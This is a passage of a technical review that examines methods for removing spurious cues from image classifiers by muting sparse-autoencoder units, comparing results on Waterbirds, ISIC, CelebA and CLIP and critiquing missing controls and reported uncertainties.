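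The penalty strength could also be a cause, since the same λ may suit ResNet-50 but not AlexNet. In that case, only the ResNet-50 results would reflect what muting can do.

AlexNet's results look like the effect of one-sided muting. Its mean accuracy across the four Waterbirds groups rose from 66.8% to 72.4%, a combined gain of 22.4 points, while the lowest group accuracy rose by 30.1 points. If the same group stayed lowest, the other three lost a combined total of almost 8 points. This is expected when muting removes evidence that had been helping one of the large groups.

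On ISIC, muting beat both DFR and SUBG with 25 or 50 labels per group, but did worse than both with 100 or 200. DFR and SUBG keep improving with more labels because they use the labels to learn new weights. Muting uses them only to rank units, and a better ranking can't change how the head uses the remaining units.

### Labels from one class

The one-class results are the most useful part of the study for medicine. When the units were ranked using 50 labelled images, all of benign lesions, muting raised ResNet-50's accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch to 74.3%. If muting produced the gain, the units found with benign images must also affect predictions on malignant ones. DFR can't run on such a set, because fitting a head requires examples of both classes.

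Labelling one class instead of two lowered accuracy by at most 3 points anywhere in the table. It raised accuracy by 4.4 points in one row, AlexNet on Waterbirds with 25 labels per group, which I think was due to chance.

The Waterbirds version is harder to interpret, because Ahsan and colleagues are inconsistent about which class they labelled. If they labelled waterbirds, the good ResNet-50 result would suggest that the network had few units for "waterbird on water" or could classify well without them. If they labelled landbirds, the result isn't evidence about such units.

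### How precise the figures are

With 100 test images in a group, the standard error of an accuracy $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}}$$

which is 4.3 points at 74.9% and 3.7 points at 83.3%. The 41-point gain on ISIC is about ten times that. The 4.9-point lead over DFR on Waterbirds is not so safe. Both methods classify the same images, so what matters is where they disagree. Suppose muting alone was right on 12 of the 100 images and DFR alone on 7. The lead would be 5 points with a standard error of about 4.4.

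Ahsan and colleagues report much smaller uncertainties, often ±0.1 to ±0.3, which they describe as standard deviations over three seeds. These instead measure how much the score varies between training runs scored on the same test images.

The figures also can't come from one score per seed on 100 images. Each score would be a whole percentage, so three scores that weren't identical would have a standard deviation of at least 0.47, and their average couldn't be 74.9. Each seed's figure may be an average over several random draws of labelled images, which would make sense when only 25 of the available images are used, but that wouldn't explain the fractions in the unrepaired scores. Alternatively, the test set may have had more than 100 images.

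The accuracy estimates for Waterbirds would be easy to make more precise by testing on more images. The standard test split described by Le and colleagues in 2023 has 5,794 images, compared with the 400 used here.

### How strong the other repairs were

Kirichenko and colleagues reached 92.9% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group with DFR, fitting each head on about 500 images. In the comparison with muting, DFR reached 83.4% with 800 images, the top setting. The published result used more labels in total, because its ten fits drew on a validation set of 1,199 images, but that difference seems too small to explain the 9.5-point gap.

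A weaker starting network doesn't explain it either. One of Kirichenko and colleagues' networks had a worst-group accuracy of only 24.1%, and DFR still raised it to 88.0%. How the head is fitted matters more. Without the L1 penalty on the head's weights, their result on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 87.7%. On CelebA, a single fit gave 85%, while averaging three gave 88.6%. Ahsan and colleagues don't say whether they used the penalty or averaged several fits.

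*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that preprocessing also affects the worst-group accuracy of linear classifiers on the features of a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds and CelebA. *Whitening* transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It significantly improved worst-group accuracy on both datasets, compared with raw features and with features only rescaled one by one.

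SUBG looks weaker still. With ResNet-50 and 50 images per group, it scored 61.6% on Waterbirds, below the unrepaired classifier. Its published score is 89.1%, with only 56 images per group. Kirichenko and colleagues got 89.3% with much the same procedure, fine-tuning all of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on their balanced validation images alone.

Researchers usually tune the settings of published methods on a validation set with group labels, which someone with only 100 labelled images can't do. Muting may well be better in that situation, but we can't tell from the table without a DFR baseline tuned as well as 100 images allow. With several hundred labelled images, the published DFR results on Waterbirds are clearly better than Ahsan and colleagues' muting results.

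The ISIC comparison has a different problem. With just 60 validation images per group, Le and colleagues used DFR to raise accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch from 65.0% to 98.6%. With 50 per group, DFR in the muting study reached 30.3%. The networks started from very different places, but I don't think the 98.6% is a fair target for muting, because of what happened to the other groups:

| Group | Before DFR | After DFR |
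|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

After the repair, accuracy was higher on lesions with a patch than on lesions without one, in both classes. A head that did not use patches should be about equally accurate with and without them. In this dataset, every patch on a malignant lesion is pasted and every patch on a benign lesion is real. A head trained on both kinds of patch could learn to distinguish them and classify nearly all the images with patches correctly without using the lesion.

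Ahsan and colleagues' test images have the same weakness. Kuhn and colleagues varied the size, colour and position of the pasted patches to match the training images, but the patches are still cut-outs. Muting with a fixed head can benefit less from the cut-outs because it never fits weights to the class labels of the balanced set.

Ahsan and colleagues also say that the other methods take more computation than muting. That is true of SUBG, but DFR only fits a logistic regression, whereas muting needs a trained autoencoder.

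### Two missing controls

The reported results include neither the accuracy with rebuilt vectors and nothing muted nor the accuracy after muting equally active units chosen at random.

Ahsan and colleagues may have plotted the score for plain reconstruction, but they don't give the number in the text. Their graph for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds shows accuracy against the percentage of units muted, so this score would be at the left end, at 0%. They refer readers to their repository for more values, but its README lists only code and data splits.

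The sharp rise in accuracy as muting begins is good evidence for muting if the score at 0% muting comes from vectors rebuilt by the autoencoder. If it is the original classifier's score, the first step along the curve both inserts the autoencoder and mutes some units, and either could cause the jump.

On ISIC, ResNet-50's score stayed between 74.2% and 74.9% whether the ranking used 50 benign images or 800 images from all four groups. Ahsan and colleagues think this is because particular units clearly encode the patch, so even a few labels are enough to find them. But lossy reconstruction would also keep the score flat, because it doesn't depend on the labels, so these results don't show which explanation is right.

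The agreement between seeds is ambiguous for the same reason. Different seeds give different dictionaries, and Li found that muting closely matched units from two of them often has different effects. So we might expect somewhat different results from muting 1% of the units in three separately trained autoencoders, but on ISIC the spread was about 0.2 points. Perhaps all three dictionaries had obvious patch units, or perhaps the choice of units made little difference.

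AlexNet provides better evidence that the choice of units matters. Going from 25 to 200 labels per group raised its worst-group accuracy from 52.8% to 58.9% on ISIC and from 41.2% to 50.3% on Waterbirds. More labels can improve only the ranking of units, so these gains must come from muting better units. The gains make up about 30% of the total improvement over the unrepaired AlexNet on each dataset, so at least that share is due to the choice of units. The published scores don't provide such a minimum for ResNet-50.

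I doubt that reconstruction alone produced the 41-point gain on ISIC. Reconstruction would have to remove most of the patch signal while keeping nearly all the information about the lesions, and I see no reason why an L1 penalty would do that unless the patch signal were much weaker. That would be surprising in a network that misclassifies so many images because of the patch. Reconstruction more plausibly contributed to the 15-point gain on Waterbirds, especially since more than one group improved.

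Both controls would take little work. The autoencoders are already trained, and each control only needs another pass through the decoder and the head.

### Why accuracy stays flat until 70% of the units are muted

After its initial rise, the same curve stays level until more than 70% of the units are muted. Ahsan and colleagues take this as a sign that the cue and the core features are well separated and that no validation set is needed.

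*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) uses a different repair, a model edit with adjustable strength. As the strength increases, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and a third dataset peaks and then declines. The decline begins when a different group becomes the worst one, because the classifier still relied on the feature being removed to classify that group. The neuron erasure tested by He and colleagues also did harm past a certain point.

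Inactive units could explain much of the plateau. Take an invented dictionary of 1,000 units, with 50 for water, 50 for land, 400 for features of the birds and 500 that are never active. Suppose the ranking code records a correlation of 0 for the inactive units. The bird units have true correlations near 0, so by chance about half come out slightly positive and half slightly negative. Sorted from highest to lowest, the list looks like this:

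| Position in the ranking | Units | Effect of muting them |
|---|---|---|
| First 5% | Water | Removes part of the cue |
| 5% to 25% | Half of the bird units | Weakens the evidence about the bird |
| 25% to 75% | Inactive | None |
| 75% to 95% | The other half of the bird units | Removes the remaining evidence about the bird |
| Last 5% | Land | Removes the rest of the cue |

Accuracy would rise over the first 5%, stay exactly the same from 25% to 75%, and then collapse. This resembles the reported curve, but the plateau does not show how well the dictionary separates water from birds.

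The stretch from 5% to 25% could look flat too, because accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls. In the toy bird classifier, a landbird on water scores −1.2 once the water unit is muted. Losing half of the bird evidence would bring the score to −0.6, and the classifier would still call it a landbird. Only birds with an unclear shape would cross the threshold. A plot of the average logit or the classification loss would show damage that doesn't change accuracy.

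Alternatively, the active units may be redundant. If hundreds of units describe each bird, a random half may work nearly as well as the full set. This would be better for the method, because a user could mute too many units without much harm, but it still wouldn't show that each unit is pure.

In the least favourable case, the ranking code puts the inactive units first because their correlations are undefined. Muting would then have no effect until it got through the many inactive units, and the early jump would come entirely from inserting the autoencoder. This would also explain why ResNet-50's scores hardly depend on the labels. But AlexNet's scores do depend on the labels, which doesn't fit this explanation unless its autoencoder had few inactive units.

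Anyone with the trained autoencoders can distinguish these cases by counting how many of the units muted at 1%, 10% and 70% are active, and by repeating the curve with units muted in random order. If the random-order curve is just as flat up to 70%, the plateau occurs because many units are inactive or redundant. If it falls much earlier, the ranking is keeping core features from being muted early, and Ahsan and colleagues' explanation looks right.

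The reported plateau is for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, and AlexNet may not have one. It would be unwise to skip the validation set for AlexNet until this has been tested.

### Muting matrix factors instead of sparse units

Vitry and colleagues ran one of the two missing controls, random suppression, on their matrix factorization method. That method also edits the activations just before the head and leaves the weights unchanged. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and a ResNet-50 on CelebA, with blond hair as the label, and ran each experiment ten times.

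| Data | Concepts suppressed | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | None | 82.1 ± 0.3% | 45.9 ± 1.5% |
| Waterbirds | Selected | 86.4 ± 1.7% | 63.8 ± 4.0% |
| Waterbirds | Same number at random | 84.8 ± 1.4% | 43.7 ± 8.5% |
| CelebA | None | 95.3 ± 0.1% | 43.4 ± 2.5% |
| CelebA | Selected | 94.9 ± 0.2% | 53.8 ± 4.1% |
| CelebA | Same number at random | 94.1 ± 1.2% | 45.4 ± 17.9% |

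The ± figures are described as standard errors, but they are more likely standard deviations. A standard error of 17.9 over ten runs would mean a standard deviation of about 57 points, and ten accuracies between 0% and 100% that average 45.4% can't have a standard deviation above about 52.

On that reading, the selected concepts beat random ones by 20.1 points on Waterbirds, with a standard error of about 3, so that result is solid. On CelebA the lead is 8.4 points with a standard error of nearly 6, so the benefit of choosing these particular concepts is uncertain. The worst-group average on CelebA also depends on few photographs, because the test set has only 180 blond men.

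Muting randomly chosen concepts raised overall accuracy on Waterbirds by 2.7 points, more than half of the 4.3 points gained by muting the selected concepts. Worst-group accuracy fell slightly, and accuracy on the harder of the two classes also fell. Random muting therefore probably pushed predictions towards landbirds, which outnumber waterbirds in the test set. A rise in overall accuracy after muting is thus weak evidence that the muting removed a spurious cue.

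The intervention is also much less selective than muting 1% of a sparse dictionary. Vitry and colleagues extract ten concepts per class, merge near-duplicates, and suppress about four on Waterbirds, which removes at least a fifth of the dictionary. Because they select concepts separately for each class, they find evidence for both backgrounds. Dense vegetation and open water appeared in most runs. Autumn leaves appeared as a separate concept in about half the runs, but one of the patches that activated it was a bird's wing with leaf-like camouflage, so suppressing that concept would also remove a little information about the bird.

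The repaired network still performs poorly, with 63.8% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, about what He and colleagues got from an unrepaired ResNet-18. Vitry and colleagues present their method as an option when nobody has labelled the cue and retraining isn't possible, which seems fair.

In their digit experiments, the method selected one or two concepts on average even in a classifier trained on digits with no colour bias, where there was no shortcut to remove. Suppressing those concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%, depending on the images used to find them. In the colour-biased classifier, suppression lowered accuracy in two of three settings. In the third, where the search images paired colours and digits differently from the training set, accuracy stayed about the same, 30.4% compared with 31.2% before.

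### Sparse units as a guide for retraining

No one seems to have published an independent replication of Ahsan and colleagues' results as of early December 2026. Other researchers have used learned features to find cues in medical images, but then retrained the classification layer instead of muting anything.

*From What to How* (2025) describes a linear melanoma classifier built on a version of CLIP adapted to skin lesions. One latent component responded to red hues, and the classifier treated redness as evidence against melanoma. Artificially changing the red colouring lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. The researchers then trained a new linear classifier while adding random amounts of the red component to each image's vector, so that the component was no longer reliable evidence.

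In the new classifier, the component had less influence and counted in favour of melanoma. This may be medically correct if the redness belongs to the lesion. Muting the component would have prevented the classifier from using redness at all. When a feature is partly spurious and partly medical, a retrained head can reverse the sign of its weight, which an unchanged head can't do.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied the detection of collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The spurious cue was the drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. In the 1,152 training X-rays, every image of a collapsed lung showed a drain and no other image did. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 units on a frozen X-ray encoder and kept the 120 units that best separated the two classes. A language model then judged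 which of these units represented tubes and drains.

They used the chosen units to sort X-rays into likely drain and no-drain images, computed the directions in activation space that separated the two, and then trained a linear head with a penalty for relying on those directions. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced groups. The penalised head matched or exceeded the balanced one in several versions. However, with only 25 test patients per group, the standard error at 56% is about 10 points, so these results are weak evidence that the penalised head is better.

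The procedure also needed drain labels. The language model received none, but the 600 X-rays used to compute the directions had been balanced by lung condition and drain, which requires labels for both. If every collapsed lung in the pool had had a drain, sorting images within each class would have revealed much less variation in drains.

Using eight directions worked better than using one, perhaps because drains vary in side, course and position. If a patch or background varies similarly, removing it will require muting many units.

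Fel and colleagues also found that when they fine-tuned a whole vision transformer on Waterbirds with a penalty on one fixed background direction, the network learned to represent the background along a different direction, which the penalty didn't affect. They had to recompute the direction every 100 training steps. Muting units after training avoids this problem because the classifier's weights are fixed. A list of muted units stays valid as long as the network and the autoencoder are unchanged.

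## Group accuracy in CLIP and other pretrained encoders

CLIP can classify images without a trained head, which is called *zero-shot classification*. Its image encoder and text encoder were trained together so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. To classify birds, a user encodes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird", and CLIP picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. The text vectors serve as the head's weights, but they haven't been fitted to the bird images.

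That makes CLIP a different test from the ResNet-50 that Ahsan and colleagues repaired. Their network learned to use the background when it was fine-tuned on Waterbirds, where the background predicted the label in 95% of the training images. CLIP learned to rely on backgrounds from web images. Its zero-shot errors are also less certain to come from the cue. If one of the two sentences fits birds in general slightly better than the other, CLIP will favour its class on every background.

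Two unrepaired CLIP models have nearly the same overall accuracy on Waterbirds but very different worst-group accuracy. Both are ViT-B/32, a mid-sized transformer that cuts the image into tiles 32 pixels wide. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* reports 68.81% overall and 22.43% for the worst group, while Yalavarthi and colleagues report 68.48% and 41.37%. The worst groups seem to come from different classes. 22.43% fits 144 of 642 images, the size of each waterbird group in the standard test set, and 41.37% fits 933 of 2,255, the size of each landbird group. Different sentences or different pretrained weights could explain this.

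### Muting units at each layer of CLIP

The CLIP study trained autoencoders on all twelve layers of the model, numbered 0 to 11. It muted units in one layer at a time and let the later layers run as usual. In its version of CelebA, gender is the label and blond hair is the cue.

They used validation images to choose how many units to mute, under two rules. Under the strict rule, they sought the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. Under the looser rule, they prioritized worst-group accuracy and let accuracy on the other groups fall by up to 4%. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test images, using the best autoencoder at each layer.

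| Layer | CelebA, strict | CelebA, looser | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No muting | 77.78% | 77.78% | 22.43% | 22.43% |
| 0 | 79.44% | 81.67% | 22.43% | 22.43% |
| 1 | 78.89% | 80.56% | 22.43% | 30.84% |
| 2 | 79.44% | 82.78% | 24.61% | 24.61% |
| 3 | 78.89% | 83.33% | 24.14% | 33.96% |
| 4 | 80.00% | 80.56% | 23.21% | 27.73% |
| 5 | 78.89% | 80.56% | 22.74% | 36.60% |
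| 6 | 80.00% | 81.11% | 22.43% | 33.18% |
| 7 | 81.11% | 84.44% | 22.43% | 28.66% |
| 8 | 81.11% | 85.56% | 22.43% | 24.92% |
| 9 | 79.44% | 86.67% | 22.74% | 22.74% |
| 10 | 80.00% | 83.89% | 22.43% | 22.43% |
| 11 | 80.56% | 83.33% | 22.43% | 23.83% |

The strict gains amount to only a few more images classified correctly. The CelebA percentages are all consistent with groups of 180 images, so the best strict result, a rise from 77.78% to 81.11%, means six more correct answers. On Waterbirds, the rise from 22.43% to 24.61% means 14 more correct answers out of 642. The researchers also picked the best of up to five autoencoders at each layer, apparently by test accuracy, which favours lucky results.

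The looser rule corrected 16 more of the 180 CelebA images at layer 9 and 91 more of the 642 birds at layer 5. The gain on birds is too large to be chance. The looser rule also did little harm elsewhere, since overall accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 68.81% to 70.07%. But the repaired model still misclassifies almost two-thirds of its worst group.

The study's main table misleadingly pairs the strict Waterbirds result of 24.61% with an overall accuracy of 71.95%, though the two come from different autoencoders. The autoencoder that produced the 24.61% result had an overall accuracy of 68.99%, and the one with 71.95% overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%.

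### Random units and CLIP's own neurons

The appendix of the CLIP study includes the random-muting control that Ahsan and colleagues lack. Under the strict rule, muting random units left worst-group accuracy on CelebA at 77.78% in every layer and every autoencoder. Under the looser rule, it stayed between 77.22% and 78.89%. On Waterbirds, it stayed between 22.12% and 22.59%. The gains therefore depend on which units the researchers muted, but this control is easy to beat because randomly chosen units are often inactive.

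These results also rule out lossy reconstruction as the explanation. In most layers, overall accuracy stayed at exactly 68.81%. Passing rebuilt vectors to the next layer would have changed at least a few of the 5,794 Waterbirds predictions, even with harmless units muted, so the method must have kept the reconstruction error and removed only what the muted units contributed.

Muting CLIP's own neurons by the same rules had very little effect. Under the strict rule, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 78.89% at layer 0, fell to 77.22% at layer 11 and didn't change at any other layer. On Waterbirds, neither rule changed either accuracy at any layer. The most likely reason is that no set of neurons helped on the validation images, so the search selected a threshold too high to mute any.

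The looser rule found some useful neurons for CelebA. Muting them at layer 1 raised worst-group accuracy to 80.56%, or five more photographs classified correctly than with no muting. That nearly matches the best result for sparse units under the strict rule, but sparse units reached 86.67% under the same looser rule, which is the fair comparison. However, sparse units had up to five chances per layer, one for each autoencoder, while neurons had one.

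### Whether diffuse cues need an early layer

The best results on Waterbirds came from layers 2 and 5, and the best on CelebA from layers 7 to 9. The CLIP study suggests that a diffuse cue, such as a land or water background, may be easier to separate in early layers, before the network mixes it with other features. A local cue, such as blond hair, may be easier to separate later. If this is right, the penultimate layer is a poor place to remove a background, and Ahsan and colleagues should have muted units in much earlier layers.

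The evidence for the CelebA half of the pattern is weak, since the best and worst layers differ by four photographs under the strict rule. The Waterbirds half has more support. With an L1 autoencoder and the looser rule, worst-group accuracy was 36.60% at layer 5 and 23.83% at layer 11, a difference of 82 birds. However, the best layer changed with the autoencoder, from layer 1 for a TopK autoencoder trained on ImageNet to layer 6 for one trained on Waterbirds.

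The drop in late layers also has a simpler explanation. A vision transformer keeps a vector for each tile and one for the CLS token, but CLIP computes its image vector from the CLS token alone. Muting "water" on the tiles at layer 5 can stop that information from reaching the CLS token. By layer 11 the information is already there, so muting the tiles has no effect, and only muting on the CLS token can help.

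Results from other encoders count against the suggestion. Working with DINOv2, Fel and colleagues pasted existing images of 64 birds onto both land and water, then averaged the differences between the paired final-layer vectors to get one background direction. They then froze the encoder and trained a linear head on a set in which the background perfectly predicted the bird type. When they penalised the head for using the background direction, worst-group accuracy was above 95%, and projecting the direction out worked about as well. A diffuse background can therefore be close to a single, removable direction in the last layer of a good encoder.

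They also tried an earlier layer, this time training the whole encoder. Worst-group accuracy with the penalties was 86% to 94% at the ninth block and 93% to 98% at the last layer, the opposite of what the suggestion predicts. These methods all trained a head with the penalty or projection in place, so the results show what the layer contains rather than what an unchanged head would do with it.

Ahsan and colleagues' choice of the penultimate layer still looks reasonable for a ResNet-50. The best way to check would be to mute units at several depths of their fine-tuned network. That would be more work, because earlier layers have a separate vector for each part of the image and no simple formula gives the effect of muting on the logits.

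### Words written on the picture

The CLIP study removed writing more successfully than any other cue. If someone writes "tiger" on a photograph of something else, CLIP often classifies the photograph as a tiger. The researchers muted 495 units in the last layer and measured accuracy on three sets of such photographs.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' set |
|---|---|---|---|
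| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Muting | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Learned prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

The learned prefix is an extra trained token placed before the class name in the text. Muting did about as well as the prefix without any training beyond the autoencoder, though it lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 0.7 points. On the third set, muting corrected the classification of a quarter of all the images.

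Written text is easier to isolate as a cue than a background, because adding a word to a photograph produces a pair of images that differ only in that cue. For water behind a waterbird, researchers have to construct the paired images, as Fel and colleagues did.

### Removing directions from the final image vector

DIAL, the method by Yalavarthi and colleagues, acts on CLIP's final image vector, the closest equivalent to a penultimate layer. It projects out the directions of the chosen units instead of muting the units, and it does this only for suspect images. Its CelebA task uses hair colour as the label and gender as the cue, the reverse of the task above, so the two sets of CelebA figures can't be compared.

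The table compares DIAL's worst-group accuracy with that of repairs that use no autoencoder. The two text repairs, Ideal Words and Orth-Cali, need no labels and change only the class sentences' vectors. Ideal Words averages the vectors of sentences that combine the class with each background, such as a waterbird on land and a waterbird on water. Orth-Cali projects the cue out of the text vectors. The table gives the better result of the two. TIE shifts the image vectors along a direction taken from text about the cue, and needs a cue label for every image. ViT-L/14 is a larger CLIP model with smaller tiles, and BiomedCLIP is a version for medical images.

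| Model and data | No repair | DIAL | Better text repair | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 73.35% | 85.24% | 77.69% | 84.60% |
| ViT-B/32, CelebA | 78.89% | 83.47% | 78.12% | 82.63% |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 31.93% | 68.69% | 64.17% | 78.82% |
| ViT-B/32, Waterbirds | 41.37% | 52.82% | 60.28% | 71.35% |
| ViT-L/14, FMOW | 18.06% | 19.90% | 19.45% | 20.19% |
| BiomedCLIP, ISIC | 42.21% | 68.42% | 41.42% | 65.87% |
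| BiomedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 44.83% | 48.28% | 44.83% | 52.17% |

DIAL beat the unrepaired model in every row, but its gains varied a lot. It was the best of these methods on CelebA and ISIC. On Waterbirds, Ideal Words was 4.5 points behind DIAL with the larger model and 7.5 points ahead with the smaller one. Ideal Words had the higher average accuracy with the larger model, 87.67% compared with 82.6%. Rewriting the class descriptions can therefore fix much of CLIP's problem with Waterbirds without changing the image encoder.

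The largest gain, 37 points on Waterbirds, came with losses in other groups. The percentages are consistent with a worst group of 642 images, so DIAL classified at least 236 more of them correctly. But average accuracy fell from 83.72% to 82.6%, or about 65 fewer correct answers over the whole test set, so the other three groups together must have lost about 300. The result is still an improvement if the worst group matters most.

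On ISIC, average accuracy barely changed (70.21% to 70.71%), while worst-group accuracy rose 26 points. A repair that only shifted the decision threshold towards the weaker class could produce the same pattern. Removing the same share of directions at random would help show whether that happened, but Yalavarthi and colleagues don't report this test. However, choosing directions by text similarity alone did worse on ISIC, so the choice of directions matters to some extent.

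The gain on the COVID-19 X-rays probably comes from a single image, because the worst group is tiny. FMOW, a set of satellite pictures in 62 classes, also shows little change. Its groups are regions of the world, which have no single visible mark like a patch or a lake. CLIP also classifies only 26% of the FMOW pictures correctly overall, and removing a cue can't help much if the encoder doesn't recognise the classes.

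Yalavarthi and colleagues repeated the test with three other encoders and found a gain every time. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 37.85% to 56.65% for EVA02-E-14-plus, from 51.09% to 63.86% for ViT-H-14 and from 61.37% to 66.16% for SigLIP, another model that matches images with text. Encoders that started lower mostly gained more. On FMOW, none of the three gained as much as one point.

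### How much depends on the autoencoder

The same repair can work well or badly depending on the autoencoder. Yalavarthi and colleagues normally use a Matryoshka autoencoder, which has nested dictionaries, but they also tried BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The table gives worst-group accuracy after the repair.

| Data | No repair | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 73.35% | 84.44% | 84.44% | 85.24% |
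| Waterbirds | 31.93% | 41.51% | 56.01% | 68.69% |
| ISIC | 42.21% | 58.73% | 66.67% | 68.42% |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 44.83% | 20.69% | 34.48% | 48.28% |

All three worked on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the gain ranged from 10 to 37 points, but the BatchTopK version also cut average accuracy from 83.72% to 71.98%. On the X-rays, BatchTopK and JumpReLU made accuracy on the worst group lower than it was with no repair, though by only seven and three images.

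The BatchTopK autoencoder also had a much larger reconstruction error, so these results don't show that nested dictionaries find backgrounds better. A fair comparison would need autoencoders with equal reconstruction error, or a version of DIAL that keeps the error.

The autoencoder's training data also affect worst-group accuracy after the repair. The usual autoencoder learned from about three million captioned web images. When Yalavarthi and colleagues trained one on Waterbirds alone, which has about 4,600 images, worst-group accuracy was 49.31%. Training one on CelebA's roughly 140,000 images gave 84.71%, almost as high as the web-trained version. They attribute the Waterbirds result to the dataset's small size. If the Waterbirds autoencoder also had eight units per dimension, it had 6,144 units, more than one for every training image.

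The CLIP study found a similar pattern and also compared L1 with TopK. The table gives worst-group accuracy under the looser rule, first averaged over the twelve layers and then at the best layer.

| Autoencoder | CelebA, average | CelebA, best | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No muting | 77.8% | – | 22.4% | – |
| L1, general | 81.7% | 86.7% | 26.9% | 36.6% |
| TopK with k = 64, general | 79.9% | 84.4% | 23.7% | 30.8% |
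| TopK with k = 64, trained on the test's own dataset | 81.0% | 86.1% | 22.5% | 30.2% |

L1 did better than TopK on both datasets, although it is known for shrinking activations. Shrinkage does less damage here because the study kept the reconstruction error. The L1 autoencoders also had far more active units, typically 300 to 700 per tile compared with 64 for TopK. Their advantage may come from weaker sparsity rather than from the L1 penalty. That would fit Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that too few active units do more harm than too many.

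Training the autoencoder on images from the dataset being tested helped TopK slightly on CelebA but hurt it on Waterbirds. At layers 1 and 3, the Waterbirds-trained autoencoder lowered worst-group accuracy to about 19%. Under the strict rule, it did not change the result at any layer.

This is a concern for the repair by Ahsan and colleagues, whose Waterbirds autoencoders were trained on about as few images. Their network had learned from those same images, so its activations may have had a simpler structure than CLIP's. But a general autoencoder isn't available for a newly fine-tuned classifier, and training the autoencoder on the network's activations for a larger set of unlabelled bird photographs would be an easy precaution.

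The ViT-B/32 autoencoder scored higher on interpretability, with an average monosemanticity score of 0.56 compared with 0.43 for the ViT-L/14 one, but the larger ViT-L/14 model gained more from DIAL on both CelebA and Waterbirds. The encoders differ in other ways, so this result is only a reason for caution about choosing an autoencoder by that score.

### A language model that audits X-ray units

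DIAL uses sentences to find the cue. In the study of collapsed lungs and chest drains described in the previous section, Fel and colleagues instead had a language model look at what the units respond to. Their setup is between CLIP and a fine-tuned classifier, because they froze the image encoder, RAD-DINO, but trained its linear head on the skewed X-rays.

The autoencoder used TopK with 64 active units. For each of the 120 shortlisted units, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 a row of the five training X-rays that activated the unit most, with the active regions highlighted. They did not give Claude the unit's statistics or any drain labels. Claude described the highlighted structure and scored it from 0 to 10.

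They ran the audit with two different prompts:

- The first named the problem, explaining that every patient with a collapsed lung in the training data also had a drain. It asked how clearly the unit marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. The researchers kept the 24 units that scored at least 8.

- The second asked only whether the unit marked something that wasn't evidence of a collapsed lung but might go along with it. It didn't mention drains, though it did give medical devices, image borders and printed text as examples. The researchers kept 38 units, 18 of which were also in the first set.

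Besides drains, the second prompt found units for electrode leads, text markers and the edges of the image. This is the main advantage over correlation with a known cue, because a hospital may not know which cues its classifier uses. However, some of these units may be harmless, and nobody has checked how often the language model labels a real sign of disease as spurious.

The researchers used the chosen units to find directions that the new head was penalised for using, rather than muting the units. Within each diagnosis, they matched the 40% of X-rays that had the strongest responses to the 40% that had the weakest, which gave 240 pairs. For both prompts, they computed eight directions from these pairs, which together covered about 98% of the length of a drain direction computed from real drain labels. The units therefore pointed to drains even when the prompt hadn't named drains.

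The effect on diagnosis is less impressive. Even the balanced head used as the benchmark was right on only 56% of its worst group, where guessing would get 50%. With this encoder and so few training images, removing the drain cue still leaves a classifier too weak to use. Muting the 24 drain units in front of the original head would be a simple addition to the experiment and would show whether an audit like this can support a repair without retraining.

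### Social bias and the effect of reconstruction

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests muting on a different kind of cue. Its method, DebiasLens, is meant to stop CLIP from, for example, returning mostly men when someone searches for "a photo of a CEO". DebiasLens trains a Matryoshka autoencoder with an L1 penalty on the last layer of CLIP's image encoder, text encoder or both. Labels are needed to choose which units to mute, but not to train the autoencoder.

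For each group, such as women, the method looks for units that are active on at least 90% of that group's images but on less than 90% of every other group's. It mutes the one with the highest average activation. It then mixes the result with the original vector:

$$v' = \alpha\,\hat v + (1-\alpha)\,v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the rebuilt vector after muting and $v$ is the original. The usual setting is $\alpha$ = 0.6.

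The test measures *skew* instead of accuracy. If a search returns 1,000 faces, and $p_g$ is the share from group $g$ out of $G$ groups, the score is

$$100 \times \max_g \ln\left(\frac{p_g}{1/G}\right)$$

which is 0 if all groups appear equally often. For gender, a score of 21.9 means that about 62% of the faces come from one gender. With the ViT-B/16 image encoder, the method lowered gender skew from 21.9 to 14.2 for searches with adjectives and from 33.5 to 21.5 for occupations. It didn't help for activities, where the score went from 19.8 to 20.0. Applying it to the text encoder worked better on all of these searches.

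These results look different when compared with the random control. The table gives the skew after muting either random units or the units for gender, age or race, using only the rebuilt vector ($\alpha$ = 1).

| Skew measured | Random units | Gender units | Age units | Race units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10.6 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 11.3 |
| Age | 90.1 | 89.9 | 72.7 | 87.8 |
| Race | 57.6 | 56.8 | 63.0 | 43.5 |

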